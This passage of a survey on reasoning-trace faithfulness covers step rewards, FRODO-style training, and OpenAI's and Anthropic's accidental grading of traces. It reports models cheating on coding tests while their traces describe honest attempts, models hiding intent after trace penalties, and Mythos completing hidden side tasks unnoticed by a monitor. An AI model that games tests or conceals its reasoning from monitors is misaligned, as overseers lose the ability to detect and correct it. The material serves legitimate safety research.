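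However, the ratio is 2 only if the situation at step ten is the same whatever happened before, as in a game where only the current position matters. For a language model, the situation usually includes all the text so far. Only one random attempt in 512 reaches the last step with nine right choices, and half of those get the last step right, so the ratio is 1,024 again. The theorem still holds, but for long traces its condition becomes very hard to meet with either kind of feedback.

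Jia and colleagues also proved that developers can get an optimal PRM without step labels if they can check answers and let a model finish a solution from any point. Developers can then score each step by its advantage, which is how much it changes the expected result. If a model succeeds 40% of the time from some point, and 70% of the time after writing a particular step, that step has an advantage of 0.3. Jia and colleagues infer from these results that the gap between process and outcome supervision in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

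The theorem is about learning a good policy and does not address faithfulness, including whether a policy uses the steps it writes. Model A and Model B both count as good policies because both solve 17 × 24. The theorem also assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards, so both kinds of feedback have the same goal. It therefore doesn't cover a step reward for something that the final answer does not determine, such as whether each step agrees with a source document.

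### GRACE and rewards for grounded steps

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, tested a step reward of the kind the theorem leaves out. Their models answered questions from supplied passages. Some questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and others were logic questions from exams. The reward is for grounding: a step is "context-faithful" if the passages support every claim in it or if it follows logically from them. They distinguish this from "process faithfulness", which is whether a trace reflects the model's internal reasoning.

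In one example, a model had to work out where the film director Mario Bava died, which the passages did not say. It wrote that the references did not state this, but that he had presumably died in Rome, because the only Polish embassy they mentioned was there. This step is correctly labelled as ungrounded, but it may accurately describe how the model arrived at its guess. A reward for grounding penalises such a step, and a model could avoid the penalty by making the same guess without writing down the reason.

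To build the dataset, the researchers collected 160,000 traces from ten models and had three language models judge every step. The judges were unanimous on 79.2% of the steps. The training set contains 6,915 traces on which the judges largely agreed, half of which contain at least one ungrounded step. People labelled only the test set of 437 traces, which the researchers chose because the judges had disagreed about them. Of the test traces with an ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

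The PRM was a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on the training set to label each step as grounded or ungrounded. A model trained this way scored 68.6 out of 100 on the human-labelled test, which is deliberately difficult. Pham and colleagues then used the PRM's labels in the reward for each solution:

reward = format + answer score + (grounded steps ÷ all steps)

The format term is −1 if the steps or the answer are missing, and 0 otherwise. The answer score measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. A solution with a perfect answer score and three of four steps grounded gets a reward of 0 + 1 + 0.75 = 1.75.

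The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each solution's reward with its group's average. They then used two larger models to judge what share of the steps were grounded.

| Model | Training reward | Logic questions | Multi-passage questions | Grounding, Qwen judge | Grounding, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
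| 1.7B | Answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and PRM | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer and PRM | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and PRM | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Training with the answer reward alone improved the smallest model's answers but made its steps less grounded. Adding the PRM raised its grounding score by about ten points and improved its answers further. The same pattern was weaker in the largest model. The 4B model's grounding didn't fall under the answer reward, and the PRM raised it by only about a point, so another training run might give a different result.

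The PRM may improve answers partly because it can distinguish between solutions whose answers are equally good. If all the solutions in a group have perfect answers, their answer rewards are equal and give GRPO no training signal. The PRM still provides one if the solutions differ in how many steps are grounded. The training curves of the 4B model fit this explanation. The versions with and without the PRM improved together for about 400 training steps, then the answer-only version levelled off and the PRM version stayed one to two points ahead.

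The grounding scores need some caution because one of the two judges, Qwen3.5-27B, had also helped label the PRM's training data, and the other came from the same model family as another labeller. Some of the gain may therefore reflect how these particular models classify steps as grounded. Padding can also raise the reward. A trace with three grounded steps out of four scores 0.75, but adding four sentences copied from the passages raises the score to 7/8, or 0.875, without removing the ungrounded claim.

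Even so, two judges gave all three models higher scores, and the models' answers also improved. This is reasonable evidence that step rewards can make traces follow their sources more closely, which helps someone check a summary or a legal argument. It doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

### Using step scores to choose training examples

Adding a PRM's score to the reward worked much less well in mathematics. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training with GRPO, including one that rewarded only correct answers and one that also added the average step score from a PRM. With the added score, responses grew longer and more repetitive, because the model could raise its average by writing more steps that the PRM scored highly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.3% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared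 with 49.9% for answer-only training. A small Llama model averaged 15.7%, compared with 23.6%.

The third method, PROF, uses the PRM only to decide which solutions to train on. The model writes more solutions than it needs, and a program separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. PROF keeps the correct solutions with the highest step scores and, in one version, the incorrect solutions with the lowest step scores. GRPO then rewards the remaining solutions for their answers alone. This makes it harder for the model to gain from padding its solutions, although the PRM still influences what it learns.

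This version raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 51.7% but slightly reduced the Llama model's, to 22.7%. A version that filtered only the right answers raised the Llama model's accuracy to 25.4%.

The filter is fairly weak. Ye and colleagues had Claude check 2,000 solutions from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with correct answers. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of these flawed solutions, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

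Claude found flaws in the reasoning behind 8% of the right answers from the model trained only on answers, and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore seems to have come from rewarding answers, although the two checks may have covered different problems. This fits the proof by Wen and colleagues that answer rewards can favour correct reasoning.

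Ye and colleagues call the share of flawed solutions a "faithfulness metric", but it measures correctness, much like trace error. They also restarted the model eight times from each step of solutions that had reached the right answer. The model trained with PROF reached the right answer more often from these points, by 9.2 to 37.4 percentage points depending on the benchmark. This is closer to a causal test because it involves running the model again. But Model B would get a perfect score on it, since it answers 408 from any point in its solution. To test whether the answer depends on the steps, the researchers would have had to change the steps as well.

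A small experiment by Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, gave a more favourable result for accuracy. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the school word problems from DeepMind's study. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than one and a half times its length. Training on this reward alone gave 63.73% correct answers, against 53.75% for answer-only training. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so the process reward probably overlapped substantially with the outcome reward.

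The traces themselves got worse. The researchers examined 45 questions for contradictions, unsupported jumps and other breaks in the logic:

| Training reward | Correct answers | Logically valid traces | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 56% | 79% |
| Answer only | 54% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 64% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61% | 60% | 84% |

The detailed results show the opposite of the abstract's claim that process-only training gave more valid steps and traces closer to the reference length. Only about 10 of the 45 traces from process-only training were valid, and their lengths deviated most from the reference. Adding a small answer reward seems to have fixed both problems, but each figure comes from a single training run. A mixture of 10% step reward and 90% answer reward was less accurate than the answer reward alone, at 49.3%, which suggests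 that the effects of mixing are hard to predict.

### When step rewards did not help

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tried many kinds of process reward and "found none to be effective". Their models had to solve long logic and price puzzles and say when a puzzle lacked enough information. The team split traces into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers, then scored the steps with a language model, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately. None of these methods gave any of the three models a useful learning signal on either type of puzzle.

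Liu and colleagues explain that good step rewards were very hard to design and differed greatly between tasks. They report no scores for these attempts, so it is unclear how badly each one failed. The rules for checking intermediate values resemble the reward that Palandye and colleagues used successfully, but the puzzles were much harder than school word problems. Before training, the three models solved less than 1% of the answerable price puzzles.

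Adding a correct worked solution to each group of the model's own attempts did help. With answer rewards alone, the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which was right half the time. With the worked solutions, it got 99.3% right. This is still process-based training under Uesato and colleagues' classification, but nobody has to grade the model's own steps.

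Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce false claims in long answers by having a language model check either every claim in the reasoning trace or only the final answer. Checking the trace improved results on questions about a supplied document but made them worse on LongFact, a set of open questions that models answer from their own knowledge.

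The researchers suspect that the judge treated tentative ideas as final claims, even when the model corrected them later. Penalizing every false sentence is also a problem for faithfulness, because it discourages the model from writing down wrong ideas it considered, which a useful trace might include. As a compromise, the team had the model reason freely and then write a summary for the judge to check. A well-supported summary is easier to grade, but the grade doesn't show whether the summary matches the reasoning before it.

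The models' answers also became shorter. The reward for factual accuracy required every claim to be correct, so each extra claim risked losing the reward. In one model trained without grading the trace, the average number of claims per answer about a supplied document fell from 14.2 to 6.2. A similar rule for reasoning steps could encourage models to write fewer steps.

### A "path faithfulness reward"

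Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, use "faithfulness" in yet another sense. Their method first shows the model the question and the correct answer, and asks it to write several reasoning traces. It then uses the trace that makes the correct answer most probable as a reference. As in STaR, the model is justifying an answer it has already seen, so the reference may be a post-hoc rationalisation.

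The model then attempts the question without seeing the answer. The "path faithfulness reward" measures how much its steps so far raise the probability of the rest of the reference, compared with a version in which those steps are masked:

step reward = ln P(rest of reference | steps so far) − ln P(rest of reference | masked steps)

If the steps raise this probability from 0.005 to 0.02, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. P2S tries different starting points in the reference and uses the one with the largest gain. The last step's reward is instead based on how probable the correct answer is after the whole trace. P2S uses these rewards only when every attempt in a group fails, because when some attempts succeed, it can learn from those.

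On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the method averaged 70.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% without the path reward. These results suggest that the reward helps a model learn from failed attempts. Zhong and colleagues evaluated only final answers, so the results are not evidence that the model's traces became more faithful.

Unlike the other step scores, this one depends on how the model responds to its own text. If the steps have no effect on what it would write next, they get no reward. But the model's steps can make the reference more probable just by using similar wording, and the reward for the last step has no masked comparison. Model B would score well there, because 408 is highly probable whatever it wrote before.

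Model B would also do well under the other definitions. A grounding judge would accept its steps because they follow from the question, Claude would find no errors in them, and they match the calculations in a reference solution. Papers that call these properties faithfulness or fidelity can therefore report real improvements even when how much a model relies on its trace hasn't changed.

None of these six training studies reports changing a written step after training and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. With GRACE's models, for example, researchers could replace a city in an early step and see whether the model then names the new city's airport. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have corrected the error without writing the correction down, because it can go back to the passages. It might also have answered from the passages without using its steps at all, and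 a reward for agreeing with the passages might encourage this.

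## Reasoning traces graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

GRACE and PROF use step scores on purpose, but several leading developers try to keep the trace from influencing the reward at all in their main training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to do this in models they later released. Their disclosures are some of the only public evidence on what happens when graders see the traces of a model trained at full scale.

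### Why developers avoid grading traces

Under outcome supervision, a trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. A model that admitted in its answer that it had cheated would probably lose reward, so training teaches it to leave such admissions out. Korbak and colleagues point out that traces are not under this pressure, so they can contain things that a model has learned not to put in its answers. For example, models that exploited a flaw in their task have written "Let's hack" in their traces. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read traces did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

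If training penalised a model for writing "Let's hack", the model could avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. As long as cheating is rewarded, cheating without mentioning it earns more reward than not cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising such thoughts prevents some misbehaviour but can also lead a model to hide its intent and continue misbehaving.

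Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure and report monitorability, and consider the results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The researchers listed process supervision among the methods that could make traces less faithful, but they did not ask for a ban on grading traces. They thought process supervision might also make models reason more safely, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

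OpenAI's policy is stricter. In March 2026, OpenAI restated in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* its commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its leading reasoning models. A month later, it described this commitment slightly more loosely, as an aim to avoid "strong" pressure. Writing on behalf of Google DeepMind's safety team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that there is now a "tentative industry consensus" on the importance of traces.

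### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had broken its policy by mistake. The error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. In the March post, OpenAI had promised to report how well its models could control their traces, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

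OpenAI found the problem when it built a system that automatically detects training on traces and ran it on past training runs. Redwood Research saw an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which describes the error and OpenAI's evidence. The graders were language models that scored records of another model's attempts at tasks, and these scores fed into the reward. Some of the records included the trace. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

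OpenAI first checked whether seeing the trace had changed the scores. Graders that could see the trace agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Any effect of the trace was therefore no larger than the effect of slightly rewording the grader's prompt.

OpenAI also found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company reran the training and again saw no effect on the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so for that model there is only the comparison over time. That comparison is weaker evidence because other parts of training can also change how a model writes its traces, and a small gain from one of them could have cancelled out a small loss from the grading.

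OpenAI also ran experiments in which it graded traces and looked for changes in them, such as whether the model sounded more confident. The amounts of training it tried did not substantially change the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure on traces to make them less informative, and it kept its policy.

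### How a weak pressure could still matter

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of its additional concern about the risk of deploying these models. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small effect on each attempt could add up, because developers now train on an enormous number of attempts.

Redwood's calculation starts with the comparison of graders. Two graders that cannot see the trace might disagree 3% of the time just because of their prompts. Against that background, OpenAI could not have noticed if seeing the trace changed the score in 1% of cases. Redwood cautiously assumes that each of these changes moved the score from the highest value to the lowest or the reverse. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so the share of training in which the trace decided the score could have been as high as

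1% × 1.5% = 0.015%

OpenAI does not publish the size of its training runs. Redwood supposes that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.015% of it would be 1.5 billion. That could be more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than in almost any published research on how quickly such training damages monitorability.

This estimate assumes that a weak signal spread over many attempts has the same effect as a strong signal on proportionally fewer. Redwood expects this to hold for the simplest training algorithms with small updates and knows of no strong evidence against it. But it says the developers' own teams probably know much more. The figure is also an upper limit, and OpenAI's data are equally consistent with the trace having had no effect on the scores.

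Redwood's main worry is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the traces that the affected grader sees, and the grader lowers the score for those attempts and no others. The share of all attempts that receive this penalty is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review prints the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. The correct value is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate of 1.5 billion tokens comes from the other calculation and is right.)

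Fifteen in a million would amount to only 150 million of the ten trillion tokens, but every one of these penalties would discourage the same kind of sentence, and the other graders, which never saw the trace, would give the model no reason to keep writing it. Over ten million attempts, the model would receive about 150 such penalties, or fewer as the sentence became rarer. Whether that is enough depends on how many penalties it takes to remove a rare habit, which OpenAI's experiments did not measure. Redwood found the experiments convincing for the properties they covered, but a model's tone appears in every trace and may respond to training quite differently from a statement that appears in one trace in a thousand.

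Such a change probably wouldn't show up in the monitorability score, because the rest of the trace would stay the same. For the same reason, Redwood thinks a monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had a goal nobody intended. Later models trained on this one's outputs might inherit the goal.

Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the grading made these models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The staff may have read enough traces to know that the model never mentioned such things in the first place.

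How convincing the evidence is therefore depends partly on trust in OpenAI. Redwood considers OpenAI's case very reasonable if the missing details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes the company reported selectively. In OpenAI's favour, it added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication.

### Anthropic's three incidents

A month before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported a similar error in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the code that calculated rewards could read the model's traces in about 8% of training episodes. The affected tasks were using a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood's review gives the 8% figure for all three models.

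Reward code that only runs tests on the model's program gives the same reward whether or not the trace is visible. But in some cases preference models, which score text by how much people would like it, received the trace, and Anthropic acknowledges that this would have applied some supervision to the traces.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning without showing it or at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long traces, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. A second, similar test showed no clear change. The increase could have come from the exposed traces, but it could also have come from greater general ability, since AISI has seen monitorability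 weaken in other new models too.

In a more reassuring test by Anthropic, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. This is evidence that, at least in mathematics, the model was using the ordinary meaning of its text and not a code hidden in the wording. The test doesn't show whether the trace was complete, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's trace gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning.

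Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents at Anthropic. During the training of Opus 4.6, a separate technical error exposed reasoning traces to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made it clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

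Redwood argues that the largest error should have been easy to find by reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance that such a sample misses all of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had a 1% chance of catching an error that affects one episode in 10,000.

To catch rarer errors, Redwood suggests changing only the trace in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes. This is much like the edit that separates Model A from Model B, except that it tests whether the grader uses the trace, rather than whether the model does. Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% error would have taken a few hours of work, and that a reasonably reliable process for preventing it would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It calls these estimates wild speculation about what happened inside the company.

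In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its traces free of such pressure. Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some traces too. Even well-informed outsiders cannot tell from a model's traces whether somebody has graded them, so they depend on developers to look for the error and report it. Redwood also notes that Anthropic had relied little on traces in its safety arguments, and does not think the incidents are typical of Anthropic's safety work.

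### Pressure without a grader

A developer that fixed every such error would still put some pressure on traces, because the same network writes the trace and the answer. If training rewards polite, harmless-sounding answers, the same parameter updates may also make the trace more polite and harmless-sounding, which researchers call spillover.

The separation between trace and answer is weak in some models. Anthropic reports that Mythos occasionally writes text resembling a reasoning trace in the part of its response that users see. Training grades that part, and its effects may spill over to the model's real traces. Redwood Research suspects that the traces of Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than those of OpenAI's models, and that such spillover contributed more to this than the accidental exposure did. It has not measured either effect.

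Redwood also expects training against traces to mostly change how often a model writes down reasoning it could do silently. Such training probably has little effect on a model's need to write during long calculations. If so, the damage would mostly affect tasks the model can do without a chain of thought, and Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they get better at reasoning without one.

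Models can also pick up habits from their predecessors. Anthropic starts training a new model's reasoning by having it imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces, and a preference for leaving it out may have passed through several generations without anyone rewarding it again. Developers have to notice this damage before they can fix it, but further training may then repair the traces, as Bakker and Anwar (2026) found in *Monitorability Is Trainable* with models whose traces had become less informative.

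Another indirect pressure comes from a common ingredient of reinforcement learning, the KL penalty. Its name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers use it to stop a model from drifting too far from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. In simplified form,

adjusted reward = reward − β × ln [ P(text | trained model) / P(text | reference copy) ]

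where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the trained model writes a certain sentence with a probability of 0.2, and the reference copy would have written it with a probability of 0.01. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with a β of 0.02 the sentence costs the model about 0.06 in reward. The penalty usually covers the whole text, including the trace. Every sentence in the trace therefore has a price, although no grader reads it.

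In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published preliminary evidence that training with a KL penalty can make traces less faithful. They trained open-weight models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The prompt described ways to pass the tests by cheating and asked the model not to use them. The models learned to cheat anyway. Without the penalty, Olmo-3-32B usually wrote about the cheating in its trace. With the penalty, it still cheated but often didn't mention it. This difference appeared in all three pairs of runs. Qwen2.5-32B often omitted the cheating even without the penalty, and almost always did with it.

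This probably happened because the model did not need to reason about a trick that the prompt had already described. Writing about the trick earned no extra reward and increased the penalty by making the trace less like the reference copy's. The highest-scoring combination was therefore a trace that looked like an honest attempt, followed by code that cheated. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code, the rate of such mismatches fell by about half. Spillover from the code to the trace might account for some of the remaining mismatches.

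The experiment used a few known tricks that worked on every problem, and a language model judged whether each trace mentioned them. It is also unclear how far the results apply to commercial models. The published training methods for DeepSeek and Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot, include a similar penalty, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not say whether they use one. The researchers ask companies that claim not to optimise traces to disclose implicit rewards of this kind as well.

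They also tried grading the traces directly. The model gained 4 points for a successful cheat and lost 0.5 for a mismatch between its trace and its code. This penalty was enough to make the model mention the cheating in its traces again. A reward on text could help here because the mismatch was visible in the text. The model described an honest attempt in its trace but wrote code that cheated. In Model B's solution to 17 × 24, the trace and the answer agree, so the same penalty would not apply.

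### Grading steps for correctness

Annotators for DeepMind and OpenAI labelled individual reasoning steps, but the graders that were given traces by accident had a different task. At OpenAI, these graders scored each attempt as a whole, and the trace was extra text that could affect the score.

GRACE also puts more pressure on the reasoning. Every solution gets a step score, which makes up half of the maximum reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored only 1.5% of attempts, and the trace changed its scores too rarely for OpenAI to detect. GPT-5.4 Thinking remained about as monitorable as before, but with so little pressure, this is weak evidence that step rewards are harmless. The evaluations also tested whether a monitor could find useful information in the trace, which a model can provide without getting its answer from the steps.

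The danger of hidden intent does not necessarily extend to step labels either. Shah and Farquhar mention a framework that Google DeepMind developed to predict when developers can safely optimise traces. Under this framework, safety depends on whether the reward for the trace conflicts with the reward for the output. The two conflict if a trace that accurately describes how the model earns its output reward would score badly. For example, they conflict when a model cheats on programming tests and training penalises traces that mention cheating.

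An honest description of how Model A multiplies 17 by 24 is also a correct solution, so rewarding correct steps does not encourage it to hide anything. But if Model B wrote "I remember that the answer is 408", that would be true but would fail OpenAI's requirement that the answer follow clearly from the earlier reasoning. Model B gets a higher reward for writing out a multiplication it did not use.

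This matters little in arithmetic, where a reader mainly wants to know that 408 is right. The conflict is more serious when the steps include decisions. In the comparison of two suppliers, a careful annotator would rightly mark down a step that gave the manager's preference as the reason for assuming a delivery schedule. The model could then avoid the penalty by keeping the assumption and omitting the reason.

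## Training an answer to depend on the written steps

Several training methods try to make the answer depend on the steps, rather than to improve the steps themselves. Some add altered reasoning traces to the training data, and others limit what the network can use when it answers. Either way, a model that ignores its steps should do worse than one that uses them.

### Causal mediation analysis

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measures this link with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that does not. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in some other way. Its direct effect is any benefit that would remain if doctors could give the drug while holding blood pressure fixed, and its indirect effect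 is the benefit they would get if they could lower blood pressure by the same amount without the drug.

For a language model, the question is the cause, the trace is the mediator and the answer is the outcome. Researchers can combine any question with any trace, which makes the separation much easier than in medicine. One of Paul and colleagues' questions asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. GPT-4 replaced Vulcan with Neptune to make an altered question, and a model wrote a trace for each version. The two effects are then differences in accuracy:

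indirect effect = accuracy(original question, original trace) − accuracy(original question, altered trace)

direct effect = accuracy(original question, original trace) − accuracy(altered question, original trace)

If a model relies on its trace, the Neptune trace leads it to say yes about Vulcan, so the indirect effect is large. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points, for GSM8K and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

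| Model | Traces written by | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Itself | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | Itself | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |

Paul and colleagues found that the twelve models they tested did not reliably use their written steps. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models less likely to use the steps, which fits the results for the two Llama models. But Stable Vicuna, which was also trained this way, showed an indirect effect (through the steps) of 45.1 points on GSM8K and a direct effect of only 2.4.

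A less worrying explanation for GPT-4's low indirect effect in mathematics is that the model often treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to the right answer. Likewise, if a model is asked about Vulcan and detects that the trace is about Neptune, not following the trace is reasonable.

The indirect effect also shrank on longer problems. For Llama-3-70B, it fell from 66.9 points on two-step GSM8K problems to 37.5 on six-step ones, although a model should need its trace more on longer problems. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the effect cannot exceed the accuracy with the original trace, which is probably also lower on longer problems.

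### FRODO and its three losses

Paul and colleagues' FRODO method trains two small models. The first writes the trace, and the second reads the question and the trace and gives the answer. The researchers train the first model to prefer correct traces over irrelevant ones and those that lead to a different answer, which is still feedback on the quality of the text. The new idea is in how they train the second model.

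Training reduces a number called a loss. Let x be the question, r a correct trace and y the correct answer. Let r′ be an altered trace and y′ the answer it leads to. The loss for the second model is a weighted sum of three terms:

- language-model loss = −ln P(y | x, r)
- counterfactual loss = −ln P(y′ | x, r′)
- margin-ranking loss = max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, y) − h(x, r′, y)])

Here h is the network's raw score for an answer before it becomes a probability. The first term rewards the right answer after the right steps. The second rewards the *wrong* answer after the wrong steps, and the third requires the score of the right answer to drop by at least 1 when the steps change. (The paper prints the third term with the opposite sign, which would reward a model for ignoring the change. The version here is the standard one.)

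In the 17 × 24 example, the altered trace has 78 in place of 68, so y is 408 and y′ is 418. With made-up but plausible numbers, the losses might be:

| | Model A (uses its steps) | Model B (ignores them) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 408 after the correct trace | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Language-model loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of 418 after the altered trace | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual loss | 0.05 | 3.91 |
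| Score of 408 after the correct and altered traces | 9.0 and 4.0 | 9.0 and 8.8 |
| Margin-ranking loss | 0 | 0.80 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.07 | 4.73 |

The language-model loss is the same for both models, but the other two terms can differ. These terms are also computed from text, but they use traces that neither model would often write, so Model B can score worse on them even if both models normally write the same text.

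However, a third model that corrects the false step 17 × 4 = 78 and answers 408 gets the same high loss as Model B. FRODO therefore trains a model to follow its steps even when they are wrong, and it would penalize GPT-4's tendency to correct altered steps.

On four sets of questions, a 770-million-parameter model trained with FRODO was 4.7 to 5.7 percentage points more accurate than one given ordinary fine-tuning on traces. With a 3-billion-parameter model, FRODO raised the indirect effect from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physics. The counterfactual loss contributed most to these increases. However, the model's accuracy on StrategyQA also rose, from 65.1% to 82.1%, so it had more right answers that could become wrong when the steps changed.

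A later test on newer models was less favourable. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied FRODO to Qwen3-8B and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. When they swapped in a trace that argued for a different answer, the model changed its answer in 98.6% of cases, up from 90.4% before training. But when they replaced the trace with dots, the answer changed in only 7.4% of cases, down from 47.0%. Training had made the model slightly more likely to follow a trace it was given, but much less dependent on having one. Its accuracy also fell, from 91.8% to 87.6%.

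FRODO's effect on accuracy varied widely. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.8 points on easier science questions but raised it by 11 points on StrategyQA. When the researchers trained on one set of questions and tested on another, the average score for how much answers depended on the written steps was 0.365 out of 1, practically the same as the 0.366 for models without FRODO training.

FRODO also needs a stronger model to write altered traces with matching answers. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, avoid this by replacing a step with an irrelevant fact and letting the model continue from there. They score the step by how far the original answer's probability falls:

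step score = ln P(answer | original trace) − ln P(answer | altered trace)

A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. The model then learns from the continuations that scored between 0.5 and 8. Lower scores usually mean the model ignored or corrected the false step, and higher scores usually mean it wrote nonsense. Like FRODO, this method leaves the model little room to correct mistakes.

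On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.58 to 1.33. In Swaroop and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, with margins of error that do not overlap, although they report no significant change in accuracy.

### Sending information through the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from a more general idea. Whatever in the prompt bears on the answer should reach the answer through the trace, and not by a direct route. If P is the prompt, C the trace and A the answer, this requires three properties:

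- **Sufficiency:** the trace settles the answer. The remaining uncertainty about the answer, written H(A | C), is low.
- **Completeness:** to someone who knows the trace, the prompt says nothing more about the answer. This extra information, written I(P; A | C), is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Model B's written solution to 17 × 24 is sufficient, since anyone can read 408 off it, but it is not necessary, since the model can reach 408 without it. If a hint in the prompt changes the answer without changing the written steps, those steps are incomplete.

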